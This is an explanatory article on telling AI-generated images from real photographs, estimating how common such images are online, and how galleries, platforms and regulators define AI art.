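
Small groups offer little protection against mistaking real pictures for AI. If each commenter independently has a 45% chance of calling a real picture AI, the majority in a group of three will make that mistake 43% of the time, and the majority in a group of fifteen 35% of the time. Individual comments caught 78% of AI-generated pictures, and the majority in a group of three would catch about 88%. Adding commenters therefore improves the forum's ability to catch AI-generated pictures much faster than its ability to clear real ones.

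Real commenters aren't independent either, because the third has already read the first two saying "definitely AI". Elmas didn't measure how much people follow one another, but this influence probably makes a small group's judgement less reliable than its size suggests.

The 85% figure for four or more comments is too uncertain to use as a rule of thumb. It rests on 27 posts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%, and threads that attract four careful comments may be the ones where somebody found good evidence. The bot's score, which draws on the whole thread, was right on 72% of the 157 posts where Elmas could compare the methods, against 64% for the vote among reasoned comments. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), crowds recruited to judge deepfake videos also gave somewhat informative verdicts, but the results depended strongly on the set of videos and the design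 of the task.

If two or three people under a post say that the image is AI-generated, a reader should give their opinions little more weight than one person's and look at what they found. A link to an older copy of the image is better evidence than any number of comments that the hands look wrong.

### Tracing a picture, step by step

The steps below begin with evidence that can settle the matter and leave arguments about details until last.

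1. Find the earliest copy.
2. Check the account that posted it and the setting.
3. Read any provenance signals.
4. Ask people who know the subject.
5. Argue from details.

A reverse image search, such as Google Lens, finds other copies of a picture. The oldest and least cropped copies are the most useful. If a copy is reliably dated to before 2022, the picture almost certainly didn't come from the current kind of image generator. A later copy only shows that the picture existed by then. Finding no copies means little for a photograph taken yesterday, but it is suspicious for one that is supposed to be old and famous.

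Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, searched for a supposed 1903 photograph of a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant. It found no history of the picture online or in print, though such a memorable picture should have one. It also found a wider version on Instagram with two more figures in the background. The person who posted that version had since apologised for sharing an AI-generated image.

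The account that posted an image can also help show whether it is AI-generated. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren And Other Celebrities* (2026) traced a picture of film stars at a 1965 barbecue in Malibu to a Facebook account that specialises in nostalgic AI-generated images. The account's habit of posting such images is strong evidence that this one is AI-generated too. For news pictures, Tuquero, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, recommends checking whether a supposed news account belongs to any official body or credible organisation. One of Tuquero's interviewees had seen accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis.

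Publication by a respectable outlet is good evidence that a picture is real, but outlets that got the same picture from the same agency count as only one source. In March 2026 the largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had published one manipulated image from three German photo agencies, which had all got it from the French agency Abaca Press. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, trace the chain back to an Iranian agency, SalamPix. Their employer, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, had also used SalamPix pictures.

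Provenance signals take a minute to check. OpenAI has a public page for checking its own signals, and Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* describes SynthID checks in the Gemini app and in Search.

A signal of AI use doesn't show whether a tool made the picture or only edited it, and that difference can matter more than whether the picture is "AI or real". After federal immigration agents pinned Alex Pretti to the ground in Minneapolis, a picture spread in which Pretti held a gun. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found that someone had used Google's Gemini to manipulate it. The picture showed a real event with a fake gun. When a check finds a signal, the next step is to look for an unedited version.

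A missing signal is weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated. Heavy cropping and compression can damage even a watermark, so the check works best on the original file. OpenAI also says it doesn't mark the output of some older models that developers use through its programming interface. One of these is GPT-Image-1.5, whose pictures participants in Tan and colleagues' study recognised only about half the time.

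A signed record attached when a picture is taken can support a claim that the photograph is real. Google's Pixel 10 phone can attach one, and Google has begun to add a check for such records to the Gemini app. Few photographs online carry one so far, so a missing record doesn't show that a photograph is fake.

A chatbot's answer cannot replace these checks. Some chatbots can now look for a watermark, but otherwise their answers are guesses. Tuquero's interviewee advises people to open the sources a chatbot gives.

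People who know the subject can explain an odd detail or show that it is impossible. It helps to ask them a neutral question, such as "What language is this?", before mentioning that anyone suspects AI. One SalamPix picture of a street in Tehran had writing on a wall that was not in Farsi, Arabic or any other language, which anyone who reads Farsi could have pointed out. If an expert sees nothing wrong, that shows only that the picture has no obvious mistakes in their field.

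People should check the details last because they can always find some that look suspicious. They should examine the largest copy available and avoid versions "enhanced" with AI, since the enhancement may have added the faults they are looking for.

### The procedure applied to one photograph

Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, fell in June 2026 and then spent weeks out of public view. On 12 July his office released a photograph of him holding a newspaper in a rehabilitation centre, with his wife, Elaine Chao. People on X soon claimed that the photograph was AI-generated, or that it dated from 2023, when he had also been in hospital after a fall. X's chatbot, Grok, repeated the claim that it was from 2023.

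Payne (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available*, ran a reverse image search that returned dozens of matches, all but one dated 12 July or later. The exception seemed to be an Instagram post from November 2023, but the link led to a different post, from September 2022, that didn't contain the photograph. Search engines sometimes show a new picture beside the date of something older from the same site. Someone looking for the earliest copy who stopped at the results page would have wrongly concluded that the photograph was online in 2023.

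People also pointed to a May 2023 picture of McConnell in what looked like the same checked shirt, but he may still own it. The newspaper was better evidence because it matched the sports page of that day's *Washington Post*. Unless someone had added the page afterwards, the photograph could not be from 2023.

McConnell's office published the photograph on his Senate website with a statement, which settles who released it. But the office was the only source and had an obvious interest in reassuring people, so tracing the photograph to it could not show that the picture was genuine.

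In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) tried both OpenAI's and Google's checks for provenance signals. Neither found any, but that is only weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated.

McCullough also asked two specialists in image forensics. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels, and Hany Farid's team at the company GetReal Security examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI. Stamm added that once a photograph has passed through the internet, nobody can verify for certain when it was taken, because the transfer can change its metadata.

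Amateurs also helped. In *Mitch McConnell Hospital Bed Photo* on the forum Metabunk, Z.W. Wolf (2026) drew on experience with film photography to explain that the faces looked slightly stretched because the camera was close, and that the light had two colours because it came from a window and a lamp. Sceptics had noticed that the baseball player in the newspaper wore Adidas stripes, although Major League teams wear Nike. Wolf replied that the player was Chris Hacopian of Texas A&M, a university team. Wolf also found that some people were quoting fact-checks of an earlier fake that showed McConnell holding a newspaper too.

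The most damaging evidence was a close-up of the newspaper covered in sharp, meaningless letters. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that the close-up came from a post whose picture was only 713 by 660 pixels, too small to show crisp newsprint. Enlarging the picture in Photoshop produced only a bigger blur. An AI enhancement tool had invented the letters, turned the player's gold chains into something like grime on his neck, and changed the Texas A&M logo into a garbled New York Yankees logo.

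The photograph is very probably genuine. No single step proves this, but the newspaper, the forensic checks and the lack of any earlier copy together support it, and the points raised against it had ordinary explanations. CBS News' *Mitch McConnell returns to Capitol Hill after monthslong absence* (2026) reported that he returned on 14 September. Most pictures never get this much attention, but the search, the date on the newspaper and the company checks needed no special training.

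The same steps gave different answers for two other pictures of McConnell that month. One, posted on 7 July, seemed to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported a SynthID watermark that pointed to OpenAI's tools. People attributed the other, a hospital photograph with possible AI glitches, to his staff. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, could not find it on McConnell's website or official accounts, and his office would not confirm it. This is a reason not to trust the picture but doesn't show that AI made it.

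## Estimating how much of what people see is AI-generated

How much to trust a suspicion that a picture is AI-generated depends on how common such pictures are where it appeared. Estimating this requires choosing which pictures to count and deciding which of those are AI-generated, and published estimates differ on both.

### Images made, posted and seen

The largest figures count images generated with AI tools. *LatentStore* (2026), a paper about storing generated images, puts Adobe Firefly's total at 24 billion by mid-2025 and Midjourney's output at more than 34 million a day. OpenAI's figure is 4 billion a week. People who use these tools often make several versions and keep one or none, so these figures don't show how many images people posted.

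AI-generated images' share of uploads can also differ from their share of views. Wei (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators where uploaders must state whether AI generated a work. Of the 15.2 million works uploaded between January 2022 and January 2024, 16.2% carried the AI tag. That average includes most of 2022, when Pixiv didn't have the tag yet and few people used image generators. In 2023, AI-generated works drew about 20% of views, roughly 8 points less than their share of uploads. They received 12% of comments but, in April of that year, 32% of bookmarks.

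The AI share of Pixiv in 2023 was 12%, 20%, 28% or 32%, depending on what was counted. The number of new works per week rose by more than half after AI images arrived, but views and comments did not rise as much. Pixiv let users hide AI-generated works, which may explain part of the gap between uploads and views.

### Four ways to decide which images are AI-generated

Automatic detectors can process millions of pictures. They give each picture a score, and researchers count those above a cut-off as AI-generated. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) labelled images from five Reddit forums this way, using a detector whose training data included a few hundred hand-labelled Reddit pictures. Any detection errors carry over into the estimated share. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested one detector on 400 images and found that it flagged some real photographs as AI-generated and did worse on partly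 edited pictures than on fully generated ones. Results also depend on which detector is used. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), three open-source detectors gave varying results on the same 4,000 images from X.

In hand annotation, people look at every item and record whether they judge it to be AI-generated. They can handle blurry or mixed posts that confuse a detector, but they work slowly, so the samples are small. They also miss the most convincing images, so they undercount AI-generated content, and the undercount probably grows as generators improve.

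Creators' own tags are free for researchers to use and cover a whole site, but their accuracy depends on the uploader's honesty, memory and understanding of "AI-generated". An uploader who expects a tag to put off buyers or followers has a reason to leave it out.

Platforms are best placed to count how often people see AI-generated images, because they know how many times they showed each picture. But they rarely publish the figures, and they can count only the AI images they recognise. Watermarks help them recognise some. In the images from X, the SynthID watermark appeared on none of the human-made pictures, but it was also missing from most of the AI-generated ones, partly because images with the mark only began to appear in late April 2026. Counting watermarked images therefore gives too low a figure, and finding out by how much requires another method.

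### TikTok and Instagram search results

AI Forensics, a group that audits online platforms, produced a widely cited count for ordinary searches. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They used new accounts and annotated the top 30 results of each search. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery (183 of 720 on 16 June and 161 of 690 on 26 June). The share on Instagram was far lower, but the audit's text gives 4.9% while its table counts 19 of 690 results, or 2.8%.

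These are percentages of top search results (videos, on TikTok), not of everything on the platform or of what people watch. A post that came up in several searches counted each time, and on average 31% of the TikTok results were duplicates. The AI count also includes videos that mix AI-generated and other footage, which made up 101 of the 344 AI results on TikTok. Without them, the TikTok share falls from 24% to 17%.

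The share of AI content varied widely by topic. Searches for #history and its translations on TikTok returned between 18% and 40% AI content, depending on the country and the date, while searches for #health returned between 3% and 17%. One hashtag about the pope returned more than 53% in Poland. The researchers had picked some topics partly because AI images about them had already gone viral, such as the picture of the pope in a Balenciaga coat, so the overall share was probably higher than in a typical search.

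Two people annotated each post separately, without seeing its caption or any AI label, and after some practice they disagreed on about 4% of posts. Low disagreement doesn't prove they were right, because a convincing fake can fool both. They marked 3.65% of the TikTok content as unclear.

Stanusch and colleagues chose search results because personal feeds depend heavily on what the user has watched before. Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-generated. If TikTok shows a user a few of those accounts, AI videos might make up far more than a quarter of their feed, while another user might see almost none.

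Instagram's lower share may not mean it had less AI content of the same kind, because the audit covered all Instagram posts, including ordinary photographs. Stanusch and colleagues expected to find more AI content among Reels, Instagram's short videos.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop*, and experts annotated 500 of them. Some of the searches used AI-related keywords, so the proportion of AI posts in the sample would be much too high for the platforms as a whole. The study therefore doesn't update these figures, though its sample can show how platforms treat AI posts. The researchers also warn that earlier audits are hard to compare because they used different sampling methods and definitions of AI content.

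### Stock libraries and Pinterest

Contributors to Adobe Stock, which licenses pictures, declare which of their uploads are AI-generated. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), the stock photography blogger Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images and 342 million others there in April 2025. The AI share was 48%, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputes the 48% figure, but the statement PetaPixel printed gives no alternative.

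The 48% is the AI-generated share of the library, not of the pictures that customers see or buy, and it probably leaves out AI images that nobody declared. Al Yonder (2025), in *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a forum post by someone working on a documentary series, reports that at least 3 of 10 downloaded video previews turned out to be undeclared AI. If the same were true of the images not labelled as AI, the AI share of the library would be about 64%. But ten video clips chosen by one person are weak evidence. There are also errors in the other direction. Another forum member replied that Adobe refuses many uploads as AI-generated, including some that aren't.

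Reports on Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas, come from journalists who judged search results by eye in early 2025. Harrison Dupré, in *Pinterest Is Being Strangled by AI Slop*, searched for "healthy recipe ideas" and found that at least 6 of the first 12 results were AI-generated. Pinterest replied, without giving a number, that AI content made up "a small percentage of the total impressions" (an impression is one showing of a picture on someone's screen). Both statements could be true, because a search for recipes is a tiny part of what Pinterest shows, and recipes attract people who earn advertising money from websites full of AI-generated articles.

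Broderick and Bumas, in *Can AI save Pinterest or has it already irreparably damaged it?*, looked at 16 trends that Pinterest had reported as growing. Twelve of them regularly showed more than one AI-generated image in the top five search results, and all 16 did in the top 20. These figures count trends rather than images, so the share of images that were AI-generated could be much lower. Two AI images in each top 20 would be enough to produce the second result, and that would be 32 of 320 images, or 10%. The minimum share is higher in the top five, where twelve trends with at least two AI images each make at least 24 of 80, or 30%.

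| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Who decided what was AI | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% (Stanusch and colleagues) | Top 30 TikTok results for each of 13 hashtags in three countries | Two annotators | June 2025 |
| 3% to 5% (same audit) | The same searches on Instagram | Two annotators | June 2025 |
| 48% (PetaPixel) | Images in Adobe Stock's library | Mostly contributors | April 2025 |
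| 16% (Wei) | Works uploaded to Pixiv | Uploaders | 2022 to January 2024 |
| At least 50% (Harrison Dupré) | First 12 Pinterest results for one search | A journalist | Early 2025 |
| 75% (Broderick and Bumas) | 16 Pinterest trends, counted if the top five results had more than one AI image | Journalists | Early 2025 |

Some widely quoted percentages are for writing and come from companies that sell AI detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 18% of the posts that users of its browser extension scanned on five platforms, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes GPTZero's 18% as about 20% of "overall social media" being AI-generated.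 Readers could easily take that to include pictures, which neither company's percentage covers.

### Correcting a flagged share for mistakes

Detectors and people both make mistakes, so the share of images they flag is usually different from the share that is AI-generated. The two are related as follows:

share flagged = (true share × hit rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

The first term covers the AI-generated images the judges correctly identify, and the second covers the human-made images they wrongly flag as AI-generated. Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

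Elmas found that members of r/RealOrAI correctly flagged 80% of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 33% of human-made ones. In a feed of 1,000 images, 100 of them AI-generated, equally accurate viewers would flag 80 of the AI-generated images and 297 of the 900 human-made ones. They would flag 377 images in total, or 38% of a feed that is 10% AI-generated.

Anyone who knows the flagged share and both rates can work backwards. The human share is 1 minus the true share, and substituting that into the equation and rearranging gives:

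true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. If the same viewers flagged 40% of a feed, the true share would be (0.40 − 0.33) ÷ (0.80 − 0.33), or about 15%.

The formula gives no answer when the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, because it then divides by zero. Judges who flag human-made and AI-generated images equally often provide no information about the mix. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the viewers had flagged only 25% of the feed, the result would be −17%, which would mean that at least one of the two rates was wrong for that feed.

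When few images are AI-generated, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated share of AI images. The 33% false-alarm rate comes from 166 real posts, so the true rate among r/RealOrAI members could plausibly be between 26% and 41%. With 40% of images flagged, a false-alarm rate of 26% implies that about 26% of the feed is AI-generated, while a rate of 41% implies that none of it is. The 15% is therefore a rough central estimate, and a survey using judges like these could not distinguish a feed with no AI images from one that is a quarter AI-generated.

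Estimates are much firmer when judges rarely raise false alarms, as seems to have been true of the annotators in the AI Forensics audit. Even if every Instagram post they marked as AI was human-made, their false alarm rate there was no more than about 5%. If the rate was no higher on TikTok and they caught 80% of the AI content, the 24% they found would imply a true share of between 26% and 31%. The 80% is a guess, but the calculation suggests that their figure was more likely too low than too high for those searches.

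Researchers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on material from before generative AI was in wide use. Two studies did this with text from web pages. In one of them, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English-language pages. It flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, almost all of which must have been false alarms. Of the pages collected in July 2026, it flagged 10% overall but over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the estimate depends heavily on which pages are counted.

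In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used old pages to estimate detectors' false-alarm rates for different languages, types of site and text lengths, and texts of known origin to estimate how much AI text the detectors missed. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They also used a different sample that covered all languages, so the correction isn't the only reason their figure is higher than 10%.

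Researchers could do the same for pictures by running an image detector on photographs posted before 2022. They would have to allow for the false-alarm rate changing since then, because phones now process photographs more heavily, which may affect the detector's results. Visokay and colleagues let their detectors' false-alarm rates drift after 2022 for a similar reason.

### What people believe about the share

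There is little direct evidence about people's estimates of what share of the images they see is AI-generated, but complaints give some idea. In the Adobe forum thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a customer had cancelled a free trial because "most images" were AI. A forum volunteer replied that the figure was about 48% and that a filter could remove them. The customer was describing search results and the volunteer the whole library, so they may both have been right. Others wrote in the thread in 2026 that the filter still let AI images through. Harrison Dupré quotes a Pinterest user who searched for hair colours and couldn't find "a single human".

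Experts can overestimate too. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% is far lower, although it is for web pages, and "online content" is broader.

Members of r/RealOrAI overestimated how many posts were AI-generated, even though they had set out to judge each one carefully. Of the 285 posts, they called 150 (53%) AI, but only 119 (42%) were.

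People may also trust their own impression too much. Pavão observes that many people believe they can easily tell AI-generated images from photographs. Participants in Tan and colleagues' test were much surer of their answers than their accuracy justified. People scrolling through a feed don't find out which of their guesses were wrong, so they remember each image as whatever they took it to be, real or AI-generated.

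The equation shows what follows from this. The table shows what share of two imaginary feeds four groups of judges would flag, given their hit and false-alarm rates.

| Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged in a feed that is 10% AI | Flagged in a feed that is 70% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of r/RealOrAI (Elmas) | 80% | 33% | 38% | 66% |
| Participants in Pavão's test | 52% | 44% | 45% | 50% |
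| Participants in Tan and colleagues' test | 65% | 36% | 39% | 56% |
| Participants in Kim and Kim's test | 85% | 14% | 21% | 64% |

In the first feed, the four groups miss between 15% and 48% of the AI-generated images, yet all of them label at least twice the true share of images as AI-generated. People can therefore miss many AI images and still overestimate how many there are. Human-made images are so much more common that mistaking even a modest fraction of them for AI produces more errors than the misses do. Pavão's participants, who missed the most, would also overestimate the most.

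In the second feed, the same people flag too few images as AI-generated. For members of r/RealOrAI, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 62% of the images are AI-generated, and for the other three groups when about half are. People would therefore tend to overestimate the share of AI images in a local newspaper and underestimate it on a site that consists mostly of AI images.

The exact percentages hold only if people judge images in a feed as they do in a test. Someone who expects few AI images will probably need stronger evidence before calling one AI, which would lower the 38% or 45%. Most people also don't stop to judge every picture. Even so, if 10% of a feed is AI-generated, people who recognise 80% of the AI images will overestimate the share if they mistake just a little over 2% of the other images for AI.

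## Deciding what counts as AI art

Anyone counting AI-generated images has to decide how to classify mixed work, such as the TikTok videos that combined generated and other footage. Galleries, competitions and online forums have to make the same decision, which affects whose work people see and who wins prizes.

People disagree about two boundaries of "AI art". The first is between AI art and human art, as when an illustrator has a model paint the background. The second is between AI art and pictures that aren't art at all, as when someone posts the raw output of a prompt. Even someone who thinks no generated picture can be art has to decide where human art ends to know which pictures to reject.

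### Steps from a hand drawing to a single prompt

| Step | What the person does | Generated content in the finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| No generative model | Draws, paints or photographs | None |
| Minor correction | Removes noise or adjusts colour with AI software | Almost none |
| Generated reference | Generates a picture to look at, then draws a new one by hand | None |
| Generated part | Makes the main subject and has a model fill in the background | Some |
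| Painted-over draft | Generates a draft and paints over it | Anything from most of it to none |
| Own-work model | Trains or adapts a model on their own pictures, then generates from it | All |
| Repeated prompting | Rewrites prompts, regenerates parts and picks among many results | All |
| Single prompt | Types one prompt and posts the result | All |

The order is rough because no single measure increases steadily from top to bottom. A drawing made from a generated reference contains no generated imagery, although its composition may have come from the model. The model draws the whole picture whether a person writes one prompt or hundreds, although writing hundreds takes far more work.

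### Corrections, references and placeholders

Software that removes noise from a photograph hardly turns it into AI art, and EU law makes a similar distinction. The AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to put machine-readable marks on the output. In guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains two exemptions, one for software that only assists with standard editing and one for software that doesn't substantially alter the picture or its meaning.

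According to the law firm Covington, the draft that the Commission circulated in May counted edits such as noise reduction and minor colour adjustments as standard editing, but not edits such as removing an object, altering a face or colouring a black-and-white photograph. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit is standard. Noise reduction can change every pixel and leave the scene as it was, while removing a lamp post may change 2% of them and alter what the photograph shows.

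Galleries can be divided even over ordinary alterations to photographs. Poli (2026), in *Filter or faux paus?*, reports that the artist Christine Texiera withdrew her paintings and notecards from a Massachusetts gallery in August 2026 over its policies on altered photographs.

When an artist uses an AI-generated image only as a reference, the finished work contains nothing generated. Whether it counts as AI art depends on whether a rule covers how the work was made or only what is in it. The Indie Game Awards and the game store Steam take opposite approaches.

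The awards' rule became widely known through *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game that Sandfall Interactive released in April 2025. According to GamesBeat, the studio had used generative AI for placeholder textures, temporary images that artists later replace. Some stayed in the released game. The A.V. Club describes a pillar covered in posters with generated pictures and lettering. Sandfall replaced the textures within five days.

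Clair Obscur won two prizes at the Indie Game Awards on 18 December 2025, and the organisers withdrew both two days later. IBTimes UK's *Indie Game Awards Strip Clair Obscur* quotes their explanation, which was that the studio, Sandfall, had confirmed using generated art in production. They withdrew the prizes even though Sandfall had removed the generated textures.

The studio's earlier statements show how easily the two kinds of rule can lead to different answers. PC Gamer reports that a Sandfall co-founder told the newspaper *El País* in June that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". The newspaper later updated its article to say that the game contained nothing made with generative AI. Both statements could be true by then, since the studio had used AI during production and had since replaced the results.

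Valve, the company that runs Steam, is concerned with the product. Its disclosure form for developers, revised in January 2026, requires them to disclose AI-generated content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork and sound. Efficiency gains from AI-powered tools are "not the focus" of the form, according to the wording quoted by GosuGamers. GAMINGbible (2026) reports that the form also covers the store page and marketing materials. Under these rules, Sandfall would have had to disclose the posters at release, but not placeholders it had already replaced.

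Developers sometimes disclose more than Valve's form requires. The studio Crystal Dynamics declared AI use for its remake of *Tomb Raider* but described the final content as "human-crafted". A commentary, *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, argues that if that description was accurate, the form did not require a disclosure.

### Generated backgrounds and painted-over drafts

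Official bodies disagree about whether to judge a picture as a whole when an illustrator draws the figures and an AI model generates the street behind them. The European Commission judges it as a whole. Under its guidelines, content that mixes human and generated material counts as synthetic, so the company behind the software has to mark the file.

The US Copyright Office instead treats the parts of a picture separately. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that people own the copyright in what they created themselves, including a creative arrangement of generated material, but not in the generated material itself. The illustrator would own the copyright in the figures but not in the street.

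Copyright can cover only part of an image, even within a single face. For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a hand-drawn illustration and a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the result. The registration excludes the realistic depth and shading that the model added.

An artist can paint over a generated draft, and the Copyright Office protects the changes if they are original enough. If the artist covers every generated pixel but keeps the model's poses, lighting and composition, someone who judges by visible content would have to accept the painting as human-made, while someone who judges by process would reject it.

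Pixiv, the Japanese illustrators' site, avoids much of this by counting a work as AI-generated only if AI produced all or almost all of it. So a generated picture with a few added brushstrokes still needs the AI tag, but a picture with hand-drawn figures on a generated background probably doesn't.

### Models trained on an artist's own pictures

Some artists supply their own training images to try to answer the complaint that generators exploit other people's work. The best known is Refik Anadol, whose installation *Living Architecture: Gehry* appeared at the Guggenheim Bilbao in 2025. Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* reports that Anadol's studio compiled the 35 million architectural images used to train the model, and suggests that this is why the show avoided controversy.

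Training an image generator on pictures an artist has compiled fully answers the complaint about consent only if the people who took the pictures agreed. Most artists also can't do it, because an illustrator with a few hundred drawings has far too few to train a generator from nothing. They can adapt an existing model, usually with a few dozen pictures, but that model was trained on other people's work. The complaint about consent then still applies, even if the style is the illustrator's own.

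An image from a model trained on the artist's own work has the same share of generated content as an image from any other generator, because the model draws the whole picture. Someone who objects to training without permission and someone who objects to machine-made pictures will therefore disagree about such images, even if they have agreed about every Midjourney image they have seen.

### Hundreds of prompts

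Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had used at least 624 prompts in Midjourney before editing the picture with other software. In 2023 the Office refused to register the work because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney generated.

The Office's 2025 report explains why the number of prompts doesn't matter to the Office. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea. The Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys ideas, while the model mostly determines how those ideas appear. It compares rewriting a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

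One of its examples is a detailed prompt for a photograph of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left out the cat's breed and pose, so the model chose them. The model also gave the cat a human hand, which nobody had requested.

The Office was less strict about inpainting, because choosing the region to change can give a user control over where individual elements go. It judges such pictures case by case. It also left room to change its position on prompts if generators later give users enough control over the result.

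In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as a picture's only author. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in March 2026. The ruling did not decide the harder question of how much a person must contribute when they claim to be the author.

Copyright does not determine whether a picture is art, since a museum can hang a work that has no copyright and a dull holiday photograph is protected. But the Office's reasoning is the most careful official attempt to say when a person using a generator has made the resulting image.

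### Four rules applied to the same pictures

| Rule | Reference or placeholder no longer in the work | Generated background | Hundreds of prompts, no repainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indie Game Awards | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Steam's disclosure form | No disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| European Commission's guidelines | No mark on the finished work | Machine-readable mark | Machine-readable mark |
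| US Copyright Office | Full copyright | Copyright in the human-made parts | No copyright in the generated picture |

The rules differ mainly because they serve different purposes. The Indie Game Awards reward work that people made without generative AI, whereas Valve wants to tell buyers what they are getting. The European Commission wants people to be able to recognise synthetic content, so its guidelines exclude icon-sized images and generated material that stays within a film or game studio's production process. The Commission drew up its list of standard edits to prevent deception, so the list may not suit a drawing forum that cares more about effort.

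Many rules are vaguer than these. The Vault artists' collective in Belfast banned AI-generated work from its 2025 Christmas market, where about 80 artists had stalls, according to The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025). A ban on "AI-generated" work clearly covers a print of raw Midjourney output, but it leaves unclear whether a trader may sell a screen print with a generated background.

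Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two thirds of the platforms had explicit policies on AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. Because platforms used a variety of terms for such content, the researchers had to adopt a broad definition, which included work that people and AI made together.

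Volunteer moderators have been writing rules too. Lloyd and colleagues (*AI Rules?*, 2025) gathered the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities and found that few mentioned AI, though the number that did had more than doubled in a year. Such rules were more common in art communities, and moderators often justified them on grounds of quality and authenticity. Those two reasons can conflict when a generated picture is beautiful but inauthentic, and a moderator who cites both still has to decide what to do with it.

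### Six criteria and where they fail

A ban on generative tools is the easiest rule to state, but it is becoming harder to follow as companies add generative features to ordinary software. This is why Valve stopped asking developers about tools that only save them time. An artist may not know whether the "remove" button in a photo editor runs a generative model. A rule works better if it names the act, such as generating content that viewers can see.

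Defining AI art by its **share of generated content** matches what a viewer experiences, but area is a misleading measure. In a portrait, a generated face that fills a tenth of the canvas might matter more than a generated wall that fills half. A painter who copies a generated picture in oils produces a canvas with no generated content, but most people would still want to know where the picture came from.

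Control, meaning how far a person's decisions determined what the viewer sees, is a more useful test than skill, because a child's crayon drawing takes little skill and is plainly the child's own. Where a person leaves something open, the model tends to fill it with whatever was common in its training data. For example, nearly all the AI-generated pictures of UFOs in an exhibition at Sheffield Hallam University showed smooth metallic discs beaming light from a dramatic sky. The same generator can therefore give one user a lot of control and another almost none.

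Meaning something by an image isn't enough to make a person its author. People who prompt usually mean something by the result, but so do clients who commission portraits, and nobody thinks the clients painted them. Choosing among results gives a person a stronger claim to authorship. The manifesto of Slopism, an art project, describes the division of work as "The machine generates. The human chooses." The Costa Rican artist Allanweird leads a rival movement whose manifesto rejects this claim, on the grounds that having the last word doesn't make someone the author of all the words before it. Schrader (2026), in *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit*, reports that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the rival manifesto.

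Allanweird's own solution is to sign pictures jointly with "Rocket", a persona built in ChatGPT. When Schrader asked ChatGPT for the best argument against this, it replied that "created with ChatGPT" would describe the process accurately, whereas two names could suggest two independent artists. This is a good argument, since the joint signature doesn't show how the work was divided.

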